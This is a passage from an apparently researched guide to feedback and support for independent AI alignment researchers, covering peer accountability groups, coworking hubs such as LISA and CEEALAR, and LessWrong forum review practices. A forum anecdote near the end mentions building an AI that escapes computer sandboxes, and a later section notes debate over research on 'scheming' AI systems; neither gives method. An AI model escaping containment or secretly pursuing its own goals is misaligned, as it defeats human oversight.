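A peer group that counts hours will therefore probably get more hours, but not necessarily better research. Monitoring the outcome would be better, but alignment researchers have no measure of progress as simple as a dieter's weight. The closest substitutes are small results that somebody else can inspect, such as a finished baseline, a proof of one lemma or a draft that a reader can follow. The evidence applies well to tasks like these and to hours worked, less well to a whole project, and hardly at all to whether the project was a good idea. Monitoring can even backfire. In one trial that Harkin and colleagues describe, people asked to track their sun exposure with a meter spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn.

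### When announcing a goal makes people do less

*When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) found that an audience can reduce effort on intentions tied to an identity, such as a law student's intention to study because she wants to be a lawyer. In one experiment, 49 psychology students wrote down two study intentions for the coming week. The experimenter either read them or told the student that the page was a mistake and would be thrown away. Students whose intentions were not read later reported acting on them on an average of 2.7 days, compared with 1.9 days for students whose intentions were read.

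In another experiment, students who wanted to be clinical psychologists could watch a 40-minute therapy video for as long as they liked. Strongly committed students watched for 39 minutes if their intention to study such videos had gone unnoticed, but for only 28 if the experimenter had read it. Weakly committed students showed no such difference. Gollwitzer and colleagues think that when other people notice the intention, a committed person already feels a little like a psychologist and has less need to do the work. In a further test, law students who had told a group their intentions felt more like lawyers than those who had kept quiet.

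All four experiments were small, and the striking result for the therapy video comes from 13 people. Glessmer (2025) read later work on the question in *Does disclosing intention make it less likely that we act on it?* and did not find an answer. But the people in these experiments resemble independent alignment researchers in one respect. Someone who has left a job to enter the field may care a lot about being an alignment researcher, yet nobody has given them the title. Announcing an ambitious agenda on a Discord server and getting thirty approving reactions might partly satisfy their wish to be one.

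The result is compatible with Harkin's because Gollwitzer's audiences learned what people intended to do, while the audiences in Harkin's trials learned what people had done. A peer group can use both findings by spending most of its time on results and little on plans. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that stating exactly how often or how well one will do something might prevent the loss of effort, because the audience could check.

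The choice of audience probably matters too. *When goals are known* (2020) reports four studies, with 890 participants according to Florida Tech's *Goals & Audience*. People were more committed to a goal when they had told someone they saw as having higher status. They worried more about that person's judgement, and performed better as a result. Klein, who led the research, says in Ohio State's *Share your goals but be careful whom you tell* that "you need to care about the opinion of who you are telling".

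This evidence suggests that peers replace a supervisor's deadlines less well than another senior person would. But a grantee can admit a wasted month more easily to peers who have wasted months themselves than to a funder.

### Shared blind spots and kindness

Adding more peers to a group doesn't help much if they all miss the same things. If three readers each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a particular mistake, at least one will spot it 66% of the time. If all three took the same course, read the same forum and notice the same things, the chance stays at 30%. Pairs and teams from the same training programme are the easiest to form, but they are also the most likely to have this problem.

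Peers also hesitate to tell each other to stop a project. When a supervisor ends a student's project, both keep their jobs. When a peer advises a friend to stop, the friend's next grant may depend on that work, and the friend will be reviewing the peer's own project a few weeks later, so it is safer for both to be kind. One career changer who posted her ideas about alignment found that her regular readers encouraged her but never challenged a premise. Strangers in AI communities did, which delighted her.

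MIRI's field guide, drawing on its own researchers' experience, recommends that conversations mostly take place between two people at a time, a "transmitter" with an idea and a "receiver" who tries to understand it. The receiver restates the idea in different words, looks for at least two possible interpretations and asks questions that would separate them. The receiver starts criticizing the idea only once it is clear. Anyone else speaks less than a tenth of the words and watches for places where the two believe they agree but don't. Talking this way would quickly expose a private vocabulary.

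Giving someone the job of criticising makes criticism less personal. When a group runs out of ideas, MIRI suggests that one member play "a mischievous Socrates" who questions basic assumptions or defends an absurd position. It also wants members to support anyone who challenges bad behaviour.

MIRI is less helpful on when to stop pursuing an idea. It advises researchers to follow the questions that interest them, let themselves get sidetracked and judge progress by their own understanding. That suits an afternoon of mathematics among friends, but a grantee with 14 weeks of money left needs somebody to ask whether the sidetrack is worth the rest of the grant. A receiver won't ask, because their role is to assume that the idea is interesting.

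Bringing in outsiders is the most direct remedy for shared blind spots. MIRI proposed that MIRIx groups occasionally exchange visitors and minutes, and recommended adding new members one or two at a time so that newcomers wouldn't overwhelm the group's habits. But MIRI also wanted high standards for membership, with a known decision-maker who could turn people away without explaining why. Such standards protect a group from members who waste its time, but if the decision-maker judges people by whether they fit the group's mood, as MIRI suggests, they may also keep out people who would disagree with the group.

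The solo researcher who had asked for an online hub later argued against connecting everybody too closely. If independent researchers form many small groups with loose links, each can develop an unusual idea without worrying about the wider community's approval. Some groups will end up deluded, but one group might find something the others would have missed. This is Wentworth's case for independence, applied to groups. It may well be right for the field as a whole, but it does little to help the members of a deluded group.

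### A weekly meeting for four people

The following proposed format combines these findings, but nobody has tested it on alignment researchers. Four people meet by video for 90 minutes at the same time every week. Ideally they know enough to read each other's work but didn't all learn from the same mentor.

1. **The day before.** Each member copies last week's commitment into a shared document, in its original words, and adds a link to the evidence: a graph, a proof, a page of draft or an experiment log. The member whose turn it is for a full examination sends up to four pages and the code or data behind the main result.

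2. **Reports, seven minutes each.** Everyone answers the same questions. What did you commit to? What can you show us? What got in the way? What will you do by next week? Members who missed a commitment name the obstacle and skip the apology, since apologies took over Sword's meetings. If the same obstacle comes up three weeks running, the group discusses whether the task is the wrong one.

3. **The next commitment.** Another member has to be able to check it. "Make progress on the baseline" fails. "Spend ten hours on the baseline and post the graph by Monday night, whatever it shows" covers both the behaviour and the outcome, and doesn't punish a negative result.

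4. **The examination, 50 minutes.** One reader restates the argument until the author agrees with the restatement. The readers then try to break it, and at least one opens the data. For the grantee in the example, somebody would sort the questions by length and see the problem.

5. **The stopping question.** Before any discussion of the project's future, each reader privately writes down whether they would start this project today, with one sentence of explanation. They all post their answers at the same moment, so nobody has to be the first to say no. If two of the three say no, the author brings written reasons for continuing to the next meeting, or a plan for ending the project.

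6. **The record, in the remaining time.** Someone writes down the new commitments and who will present next. Every eighth week an outsider with a different view of alignment joins the examination and answers the stopping question too.

Over a six-month grant, the group examines each member's work six or seven times. The meetings, plus an hour of reading in most weeks, take a little over two hours a week, or about 6% of a 40-hour week.

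In the earlier calculation, about 44% of the time was wasted with a monthly advisor who had a 50% chance of noticing a mistake at each meeting. If the group does as well at each monthly review, and the short reports give it a 15% chance in each of the other three weeks, the waste falls to about 31%, not much more than with an advisor every two weeks. The 15% is a guess, and the estimate applies only to mistakes that at least one member can see.

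Groups like this one usually end when people stop turning up, as Sword's did. Members could agree at the start to meet for eight weeks and then decide whether to continue, so that anyone who wants to leave can do so without making excuses. If someone misses two meetings in a row, another member should phone them, because a grantee who has stopped working is likely to avoid the meeting where they would have to admit it.

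## Shared offices and coworking hubs

People who share an office can meet without arranging the calls that a peer group needs to keep going. Several hubs now offer desks to people who work on AI safety. Their staff generally have no duty to check members' research, so the benefit to an independent researcher depends mostly on who else works there and whether they talk to each other.

### What an office can supply

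Chance conversations can reveal mistakes that a researcher doesn't know to ask about. The grantee with the flattery project has no reason to book an urgent call about a result that looks excellent, but might mention it at lunch to someone who asks how long the questions are.

An office also makes it easy to ask for small favours. LISA, a charity, opened a shared office in London in September 2023. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* (Fox, Brozowski and colleagues) gives the examples of finding help to set up software and arranging ten minutes with someone who will argue against your latest idea. A researcher working alone might lose a day to the software and never get round to seeking the criticism.

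Colleagues in a shared office can see when a member arrives and leaves, which helps with deadlines as co-working by video does. Somebody in an office might have noticed rmoehn's dawdling before he did. They would have been less likely to notice that his plan was wrong, because it is hard to tell from watching someone work whether the problem is useful.

Hubs also help people meet each other. The organisers of ML4Good UK, a machine learning bootcamp, met while staying at CEEALAR, a residential hub in Blackpool, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation. Meeting established researchers can also help with funding. FAR.AI, the research organisation Gleave leads, makes grants to academics and independent researchers, but according to its *Programs*, it can currently consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record.

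Membership can serve as a credential, because outsiders can infer that somebody has vetted the researcher. LISA planned to admit as residents mainly people with a record of good safety research or a convincing reference. Newcomers with neither would therefore have trouble getting this credential.

LISA also planned annual fellowships that would give individual researchers something close to supervision, which an ordinary desk does not include. Fellows would meet LISA's research director every two weeks for criticism and report on their progress every three months.

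### Whether being close makes a difference

People who choose to work near each other might have collaborated anyway, so a fair test of whether proximity increases collaboration requires cases where something other than their own choice brought them together. Economists have found a few such cases outside alignment.

At the Jussieu campus in Paris, asbestos removal forced laboratories to move, and builders' constraints largely determined where they went. Christian Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, found that putting two laboratories in the same place made joint research between them 3.5 times as likely. The effect came mostly from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Sharing a location led to more weak projects as well as more strong ones, perhaps because people who meet every day will try ideas they wouldn't travel to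 discuss. Laboratories that had shared a location kept collaborating after they moved apart.

Distance affects how knowledge spreads even within a building. *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2022) studied a large American technology hub that assigned offices to its 251 startups at random. A startup was more likely to adopt a web technology that a close neighbour already used. The effect disappeared beyond 20 metres, and startups at opposite ends of a floor influenced each other no more than startups on different floors. Startups that socialised but were unlike each other shared the most knowledge. A grantee who sits in a quiet corner or among people with the same training may therefore gain little from the rest of the building.

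Even a short meeting can make collaboration somewhat more likely. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady, Ganguli and colleagues ran an experiment at Harvard Medical School, randomly assigning scientists interested in a grant competition to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Attending the same session raised the chance that two scientists would apply together by 75%, but only from 0.16% to 0.28%. If the same effect held for a newcomer who spent a session with each of 100 people at a hub, they would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of an extra joint application. Months of shared lunches should do better than a single session, but the figures give little reason to expect a collaborator to turn up by luck.

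The scientists and founders in these three studies already had employers or companies, and the studies measured collaboration or the spread of tools. The results give good reason to think that an office helps people find each other, but nobody has tested whether office neighbours catch a solo researcher's mistakes.

### Getting a desk in 2026

Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, has seven floors and houses more than 25 organisations. It offers ongoing access only to selected individuals and teams, but independent researchers can apply for its Visiting Fellowship, which takes a new cohort every quarter. FAR.AI runs a smaller hub, FAR.Labs, in the same city. CEEALAR provides bedrooms as well as desks for 15 to 20 people. The table gives the terms for individuals in 2026, except for LISA's prices, which date from August 2025.

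| Hub | Cost to the researcher | Who can apply | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, London | £30 a day, £120 a week or £450 a month for a shared desk; meals extra | Mostly people with a research record or a strong reference | By the day, week or month |
| Constellation, Berkeley | Free, with travel, housing and meals, but no stipend | People working full-time on AI safety | 3 to 6 months, at least 3 days a week |
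| FAR.Labs, Berkeley | Free for short visits; longer memberships are priced to cover running costs | Individuals and organisations working on AI safety | Up to 4 weeks free |
| CEEALAR, Blackpool | £0 to £900 a month, including a room and food | People with a clear project; no credentials needed | 6 weeks at first, up to 12 months |
| Foresight Institute, San Francisco and Berlin | Free; grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000 | Projects that use AI as their main tool | Regular attendance or intensive visits |

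LISA's monthly pass saves money only for people who come at least four days a week. Coming three days a week costs about £390 a month at the daily rate. Lunch and dinner cost an extra £340 a month. Six months of meals and a shared desk on the monthly pass therefore cost £4,740, or about 12% of a $52,500 grant. CEEALAR's highest price for the same period is £5,400, which includes a bedroom.

Pivotal held its 2026 summer fellowship at LISA, and LASR Labs, another training programme, is basing its winter 2027 cohort there. But individual grantees have weaker access to the building than organisations do. LISA's *Membership overview* (December 2025 version) describes visiting membership as a way for individuals who mainly work elsewhere to come in occasionally, while member organisations can reserve fixed desks and private offices. LISA can also withdraw anyone's membership at its complete discretion.

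Donors pay for much of this. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 to LISA, and the donor, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave another £640,000 over two years towards the coworking space. Together, the two grants equal a year's fees for about 350 shared desks. LISA can subsidise members who couldn't otherwise afford to do leading safety research, so grantees with little money may want to ask about a subsidy before ruling LISA out.

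FAR.Labs also drew most of its early members from organisations. It opened in March 2023, and about six months later FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* put its membership at about 30, mostly from four organisations. FAR AI hoped to reach 40 to 50 members, including "perhaps a handful" of new independent ones. Anyone unsure whether an office would help can use the free visit as a trial.

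The Foresight Institute offers the most generous package of funding, desk space and computing power for an individual, but it covers a narrow range of topics. Its 2026 call, which closed on 31 October, covered computers that individuals or communities own, better ways for people and AI systems to coordinate, and AI-driven work in biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Many ordinary alignment projects wouldn't qualify. Review takes about three months and unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback, so researchers won't learn much about the quality of their plans by applying.

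Constellation also runs a Founders Residency, which gives three to six founding teams desks for six months and a staff member who knows their organisation. It refers people who are still deciding what to build to its Astra Fellowship, which pairs them with a senior mentor. Constellation's sample day for a founder includes coffee at 8:45, a meeting at 10:30, a talk over lunch, a walk at 1:30 and uninterrupted work from 2:00 until dinner at 6:30. That schedule might be ideal for someone looking for an engineer to hire, but it could take up every morning for a researcher trying to finish a proof.

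CEEALAR is easier for newcomers to get into because it welcomes career changers and people without credentials, but residents may meet fewer experienced researchers there than in Berkeley or London. CEEALAR expects residents to direct their own work, and decides on extensions of up to three months at a time based on their progress, contribution to the community and fit with its aims. This review gives residents an outside judgement on their project far earlier than a funder's renewal decision would.

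Even a very cheap office can attract few people. AI Safety Hub Serbia opened in Belgrade in 2023 with three rooms that together cost about €550 a month. At €150 a desk, four tenants would have covered the rent. Belgrade AI Safety's *AI Safety Serbia Hub*, a funding appeal under the project's new name, reported after ten months that one researcher worked there most days and others visited occasionally. The money for rent ran out in 2024, and Dušan Nešić, who ran the hub as a volunteer, paid the difference himself.

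Austin Chen, one of the hub's donors, feared that small grants would keep it open without attracting enough people to make it valuable. New hubs often have this problem because their first tenants get a desk but hardly any colleagues. Nešić reported that Serbian academics unexpectedly took him more seriously once he had a physical office to offer them.

### Why Lightcone closed its offices

The best-documented decision to close a hub concerns the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley. Lightcone, the team behind the LessWrong forum, opened them in August 2021 for people trying to reduce risks to humanity's survival, along with others from the overlapping effective altruism and rationalist communities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The rationalist community, which grew up partly around LessWrong, tries to improve how people reason.

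Between 500 and 600 people used Lightcone's offices at some point, and about 100 had more or less permanent access. Rent cost $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000, and contractors $5,000. With about $75,000 a year for staff time, the total was roughly $1.4 million a year, or $1,160 a month for each of the 100 regular users. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone started in a flexible WeWork space that it could open within three weeks, and then spent a year deciding where to move.

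In January 2023 Oliver Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told users that the offices would shut on 24 March. The main reason was Habryka's doubts about the surrounding community, rather than money. He had built the offices on the assumption that this community was roughly on track to solve important problems, so helping it grow would do good. He had begun to doubt this before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, later convicted of fraud, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Habryka thought the dishonesty at FTX wasn't very different from how the wider community behaved, and he no longer wanted to help that community grow indiscriminately.

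Many of Habryka's reasons for wanting to close the office concerned AI alignment itself. He suspected that research on training AI with human feedback had made the technology easier to sell and attracted investment, and that alignment ideas had helped to start the leading AI companies. He also thought many people who said they were doing alignment research mainly wanted to make the field look legitimate. One commenter disagreed and guessed that this was true of only 10 to 20% of the field. Habryka could accept every claim about the benefits of proximity and still want to close the office, because making researchers more productive is harmful if their research is.

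Some of his other reasons apply more directly to people who work alone. He gave in to strong social pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people, and came to think this was "probably a terrible mistake". Independent researchers with unusual ideas and few contacts seem particularly likely to be excluded this way. Several people also told him that they thought more clearly after getting away from Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work had improved. Someone who replied to Lightcone's announcement blamed a high-stakes but ambiguous status hierarchy in the area, saying it made people feel they had to adopt certain views to show good judgement.

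Pace put more weight on the office as a product. Once a team has promised people desks, it can't easily experiment on those people, and he thought he would need to spend at least a fifth of his week there to notice problems. Members hadn't invested much in each other, and he saw few new projects come from collaborations in the office, except between people who already had a long history together. Exceptions included regular mathematics talks and sessions led by Wentworth. Pace had also let in many people because they were in good standing with the community rather than because he admired their work.

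Users gave a more favourable picture. One person who had worked there during a summer with MATS estimated that talking to alignment researchers made them learn more than three times as fast as they had without such people around. They were also being mentored through the programme, so the office doesn't account for all of the gain. Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organisations with their main office there, along with 13 other users, and learned of benefits he hadn't known about. One commenter believed that the organisations had within weeks raised money for a new office. FAR.AI, one of the three, opened FAR.Labs in Berkeley the same month that the Lightcone Offices closed.

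Nobody measured users' research before and after they joined, so the office's closure is weak evidence on whether office space helps an individual researcher. Pace's observation about new projects is more useful because it came from someone who had wanted the office to succeed, and it is consistent with the Harvard experiment, in which the chance of a joint application was very small.

Lightcone went on to run another venue, Lighthaven, which mostly hosts programmes and events. By early 2025 only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's own staff, worked there permanently. Lighthaven charges for most things, which the team says has made relations with users less "weird and sycophantic". A researcher who depends on a free desk has a reason to please the host, as a grantee has to please a funder, and can disagree less freely than someone who pays £450 a month.

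### User surveys and a better test

Hubs mostly judge themselves by what their users say and where they go next. CEEALAR requires everyone to complete a survey before leaving. Its *End of Stay Report* tells residents that their answers help CEEALAR show funders that it is effective, which gives grateful residents some reason to be generous. In *Our Alumni*, one former resident calls CEEALAR "the perfect runway" for a new career, and Constellation publishes similar praise from researchers who work there. Such comments can show what people value, but hubs are unlikely to publish comments from people whose stays were unproductive.

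Career outcomes are also weak evidence that shared offices help. LISA reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute had hired some of its residents. LASR Labs, whose participants work at LISA, reports that 90% of its earlier participants have gone on to jobs in AI safety or security. But LISA chose residents for their research records, and LASR Labs also selects its participants and gives them supervisors, so these people might have done equally well without the office. Pivotal warns that its own satisfaction score of 8.8 out of 10 could be "easily gamed" and isn't the same as research impact.

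A lottery for desks would remove the selection effect, just as offering paid advisors at random would. Suppose a hub has 20 desks and 40 independent applicants it would admit. It assigns the desks by lottery and asks all 40 applicants to take part in the study, perhaps for a small payment. As in the advisor trial, outsiders judge the work blind a year later. The study should also record new collaborators, abandoned projects, burnout and who is still doing research. Anyone who wins a desk but doesn't use it should still be counted with the winners, because dropping them could leave a more motivated group and bring back the selection effect.

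The main obstacle is sample size. With 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, far larger than most support programmes could plausibly produce. With 100 in each, it could detect a difference of about 0.4, the average effect of monitoring progress in the trials that Harkin and colleagues combined. To reach that size, several hubs would have to run the same lottery for a few years and pool the results. In the meantime, any hub could assign desks at random among people already admitted, as the American startup hub did, and record who helps whom. This would deny nobody a place and show whether it matters who sits nearby.

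### Money, visas and never leaving work

For most grantees, moving near a shared office costs more than the desk itself. Someone who leaves a cheap town for London or Berkeley has to find a room for six months, may still be paying rent at home, and may have a partner who can't come. Constellation's fellowship covers housing, but it pays no stipend and allows at most six months in any two years, so a grantee still needs income from elsewhere and a plan for afterwards.

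Visa rules exclude some people altogether. Most of CEEALAR's residents come to Britain without a visa or on a standard visitor visa, which wouldn't suit everyone who wants to stay for a year. Nešić set up the Belgrade office partly for researchers from Russia and China. Under the Serbian rules he described in 2023, they could stay for 30 days at a time and start a new stay by crossing the border, as often as they liked, while citizens of most Western countries could stay for 90 days in every 180. When a reader pointed out that the published rules referred to visits but not work, Nešić replied that people could work there without a residence permit. A researcher should confirm that with a lawyer before moving.

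Working close together also makes people think alike. In Catalini's study, laboratories that shared a location became more alike in the topics they studied and the papers they cited, and those that separated became less alike. Fox and colleagues planned to guard against groupthink at LISA by supporting many research agendas, and expected some of them to fail. That is sensible, but residents who choose whom to eat with can still end up talking only to people who agree with them. Laboratories in Catalini's study kept collaborating after they separated, so a researcher with an unusual agenda might do best to spend a few months at a hub, make contacts and then leave.

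Shared offices can influence more than people's choice of research topics. A participant in Constellation's Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists who build projects to support the field, described how a close colleague in the summer of 2026 was bothered to find that he had picked up the gestures and speaking rhythm of people around him, so closely that somebody else could tell who had influenced him. In Berkeley, people could talk about AI with colleagues over lunch, go home to housemates who worked on AI and spend the weekend with friends from the field.

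Another resident arrived well connected and fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in AI safety, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout. The resident already had trouble separating work from personal life, and living among people who did the same work made that harder. A senior programme manager suggested that high moral stakes also contribute, since someone who believes their work might help prevent a catastrophe can always find a reason to keep working.

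In a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and the figures don't separate people who work at hubs from people who work at home. The participant who described that summer was mostly glad to have been at Constellation and wasn't sure how common the problems were. The researcher who took the ARENA course in London found similar company excellent for their mental health. The same environment may therefore help someone who is lonely but exhaust someone who already can't stop working.

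Grantees can get much of the company a shared office offers without spending all their time there. Constellation asks participants in both its fellowship and its Founders Residency to come in only three days a week, which leaves two for uninterrupted work elsewhere. Sharing a flat with people outside the field, or keeping up with old friends and former colleagues, makes it easier to stop thinking about AI in the evening. Those people may also be the first to notice when a researcher's ideas no longer make sense to anyone outside the office.

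## Forum posts and public comments as a source of guidance

A researcher who can't move to Berkeley or London can still reach people there by posting work online. Much of the public discussion of independent alignment research happens on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller, more selective site that the same team runs. Posting is free and comments can arrive within hours, but nobody is obliged to reply.

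### Getting past the moderators

Anyone can register on LessWrong, but moderators check each new user's first post or comment before it appears. In its guide for new users, LessWrong advises them to make their point early, address existing arguments and write for the site's own readers. Newcomers who write about AI face a particularly high standard, because the subject attracts so many of them. Moderators put rejected submissions on a public page, without the author's name, so that others can check the moderators' decisions.

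Rejected authors get an explanation, though much of it is standard. As LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* describes, moderators tick reasons on a list, and each tick sends the author a longer prepared message. They have told some authors that they receive many AI essays every day and can't review them all thoroughly. A rejection is therefore weak evidence about the idea. The moderators recommend trying again with a short post that makes only the strongest argument, which may be hard for someone who has worked alone for months and wants to present the whole theory.

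Open threads, where people ask questions and suggest ideas, have much lower standards for what to post. The grantee with the flattery project could ask there in the first week whether anyone has already tried it.

The Alignment Forum is harder to join. According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, it had between 50 and 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally wasn't enough to qualify for membership. Non-members can submit a post and get a decision within three days, and rejections include at least one sentence of explanation. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime, so submitting it doesn't delay publication there.

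*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* describes a researcher who spent about eight months on summaries of 70 interpretability papers, finishing them with a co-author in April 2021. The post appeared on the Alignment Forum under his name, but he couldn't answer comments there because he wasn't a member. The moderators told him they almost never invited anyone without a long record of alignment work they thought was good, because every member can promote other people's posts. Under rules published that August, authors can answer comments on any of their posts that a member promotes.

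### Rules on AI-written text

In 2026 LessWrong tightened its rules on text from language models. Anything a model wrote or substantially rewrote has to go in a marked block that names the model, even if a person edited it afterwards. Authors can still use models for research, light editing and code. A detector scores the text outside the marked blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. This now applies to established users too, whom moderators had treated inconsistently. A newcomer's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of marked blocks.

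The moderators made the rule because readers take a sentence as evidence of what its author believes. If a commenter asks why the author is so confident, and a chatbot added the confidence, the exchange has wasted everyone's time. Someone who works alone and wants criticism of their own reasoning has more reason than most to care about this. The rule probably also keeps out many of the false breakthroughs that people write with chatbots.

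Neel Nanda objected that the rule, as written, seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He dictates a rough draft, has a model clean it up in his style, and edits the result. The moderators answered that light editing of dictated text was fine, and that their detector had scored his posts at zero. Nanda then suggested letting authors declare that they stood by every word. The moderators refused because they had found that even many highly rated users misjudge how much a model has changed their meaning. Authors who aren't sure can ask the moderators to check a draft before publishing.

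In *A letter to the Editor*, a newcomer called Richard argued that the site should publish an informative post even if AI had helped to write it. Someone replied that in practice the policy is mostly about quality. The EA Forum (2026), which serves the effective altruism movement, labels posts instead. It had asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed it without needing to, and others claimed to have substantially edited text when they hadn't. In July it began testing automatic labels based on a detector's score.

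### Who sees a post and who replies

LessWrong counts votes as "karma", which largely decides how prominently a post appears. Users are supposed to vote for what they want to see more of, and votes from people who have received many upvotes count for more. Comments have a separate vote for agreement, but the guide for new users describes no such vote for posts. An author therefore can't tell from a low score whether readers found the argument wrong, dull or off-topic.

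Moderators feature a few posts by "curating" them. They curated Wentworth's guide to independent research because it matched their view of how people enter the field and because people they trusted had endorsed it. Through weighted votes and curation, regular users largely decide which posts appear alongside newcomers' work. An early survey of 34 Alignment Forum users gives some idea of what they want to see. On a five-point scale of how often they wanted to see each kind of post, new theoretical alignment research scored 4.4 and interesting technical ideas with no clear link to alignment scored 2.2. A researcher who borrows an idea from another field should therefore explain its relevance to alignment in the first few lines.

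LessWrong also runs an annual review, in which users nominate, discuss and vote on posts from the previous calendar year. The results for 2023 came out in February 2025. The review gives neglected posts a second chance and shows which ideas people went on to use, but it comes too late for a researcher on a six-month grant. Reviewers may also lack evidence about whether advice works. One thought Wentworth's guide seemed right, but wanted to hear from someone who had become an independent researcher by following it.

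In its first three years, the AI Alignment Forum published about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, an average of about 4.5 comments per post. The average doesn't show how many posts got no comments, and it includes authors' own replies and one-line thanks. Nobody has published the share of posts that got no substantive reply, or compared the responses that unknown and well-known authors receive.

Three posts about research practice show how much the response can vary, though they are too few to support an estimate. Wentworth's guide drew roughly 18 threads of replies. About a third questioned or qualified his advice, and a similar number mainly thanked him. A 2025 plan for reviewing alignment papers drew two threads. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that a new academic journal was open for submissions. Their post had 89 karma and no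 comments. All three posts had well-connected authors, and none reported a technical result. Difficult proofs posted by unknown researchers probably go unanswered more often.

### A proposal from draft to revision

The journal's organisers developed the idea for it partly in public. The idea concerns how to review research and isn't a result about AI, but the record covers every stage from a first trial to a revised version.

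In 2024 about 120 people attended ILIAD, a conference on alignment, and the organisers decided to publish some of the papers. They asked each author to review two other papers, assigned at random. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), people often reviewed work outside their expertise as a result, and it took more than eight months to publish nine papers.

The organisers drafted a new plan, discussed it privately with Habryka and posted it on LessWrong. They proposed paying about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, and having a reviewer write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. They also asked readers specific questions, including whether payment would make them more or less likely to review.

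Nobody answered that question in either thread. One reader wanted the website to link to public discussion of each paper. The organisers were wary of seeming to endorse particular discussions and preferred to leave the choice to authors. Another reader asked whether three possible papers would be in scope. The organisers said they would consider a topic if it was worth studying and no other venue could review it substantially better, which was more useful guidance than the plan had contained.

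The organisers then tried the payments at the second conference, in August 2025. Reviewers and authors rarely quarrelled over the public summaries, though the organisers had feared they might. The first reports arrived promptly, but follow-up replies were slow. The Alignment Journal proposed a revised scheme of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. A good review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The journal launched with paid reviewers and a bonus for speed.

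Readers' comments clarified two details of the process, but most of the important changes came from running it. The organisers discovered the mismatched reviewers and slow replies by trying to publish papers. Similarly, comments can improve an alignment researcher's description of an experiment, but they seldom make up for not having run it.

### What commenters catch and what they miss

Public comments are useful for finding earlier work, because one reader among hundreds may happen to know it. In the comments on Wentworth's guide, a reader who researched ways to break out of computer sandboxes (which isolate untrusted programs) wondered about building a simple AI that escapes from them, and then a sandbox that could contain it. Someone replied that researchers had already written guidelines for AI containment. The reader was new to the field and hadn't known about them.

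Readers can also find a weak step in an argument without anyone having to arrange a meeting. Wentworth had recommended both graduate-level skills and a broad technical background. A student in the seventh year of a doctorate pointed out that these conflict, because doctoral programmes narrow after the first year or two. Wentworth strongly agreed, and added that much of the relevant material is taught at graduate level but that finishing the degree isn't necessary.

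Commenters give sustained guidance much less often. Another reader, who had just resigned from a job and had about three years of savings, asked how to find out quickly whether they were suited to alignment research. They were considering an eight-week trial. Commenters suggested 12 to 16 weeks instead, and recommended writing up the process more carefully than the results. One more commenter proposed skimming a range of research agendas, reasoning that anyone who can't form a view about which are promising probably isn't suited to independent work. The advice was sensible, but nobody who gave it was responsible for checking on the trial's progress.

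Telling someone to drop a project is harder still. A commenter sees one post and usually doesn't know how long the work took, what else the researcher tried or how much money remains, so suggesting an improvement or saying nothing is easier. The kind comments that Hobbhahn's typical grantee receives leave the decision whether to stop entirely with the grantee. An author who wants an opinion on stopping should state how much more time and money the project would take and ask whether readers would continue.

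Asking directly also helps researchers get ordinary feedback. Wentworth warns that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, because explaining a disagreement takes effort, but says they are much more likely to respond to a private message. He also advises putting examples before the general explanation. LessWrong has offered help before publication too, including a service launched in 2021 that gave established users feedback and proofreading on their drafts.

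Steven Byrnes took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 while working in industry, at first hoping only to write helpful comments on other people's forum posts. The first original ideas he published turned out to be bad. He then blogged about different ideas for about a year before applying to the LTFF. It rejected him, with advice about what was missing, but someone passed his application around and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. Byrnes doesn't say how much he learned from comments. But he had a salary while he made his early mistakes, and by the time he applied, funders could read his later posts.

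In a comment on Wentworth's guide, another independent researcher, aged 50, wrote that seeing LessWrong as a social site for researchers who prefer particular problems and styles is about as accurate as seeing it as a place that welcomes every new idea, so good new ideas may draw little interest there. He advised, "Don't tie your sense of self-worth too strongly to this forum." This matters most for people with no colleagues, who may judge their work only by the upvotes and comments it gets.

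### A field that reviews itself

Forum readers also share many assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from academics in natural language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. It also quotes researchers who compare work on "scheming" AI systems, which would secretly pursue their own goals, to studies of ape language from 50 years ago. They think a small, overlapping group of authors worried about the same danger may be too ready to see it in ambiguous behaviour.

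When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in academic venues, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write academic papers, or that they were too busy. The first reason applies least to independent researchers, who may be outside both academia and these researchers' network. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that choosing people he already knew was much easier than vetting strangers from the internet.

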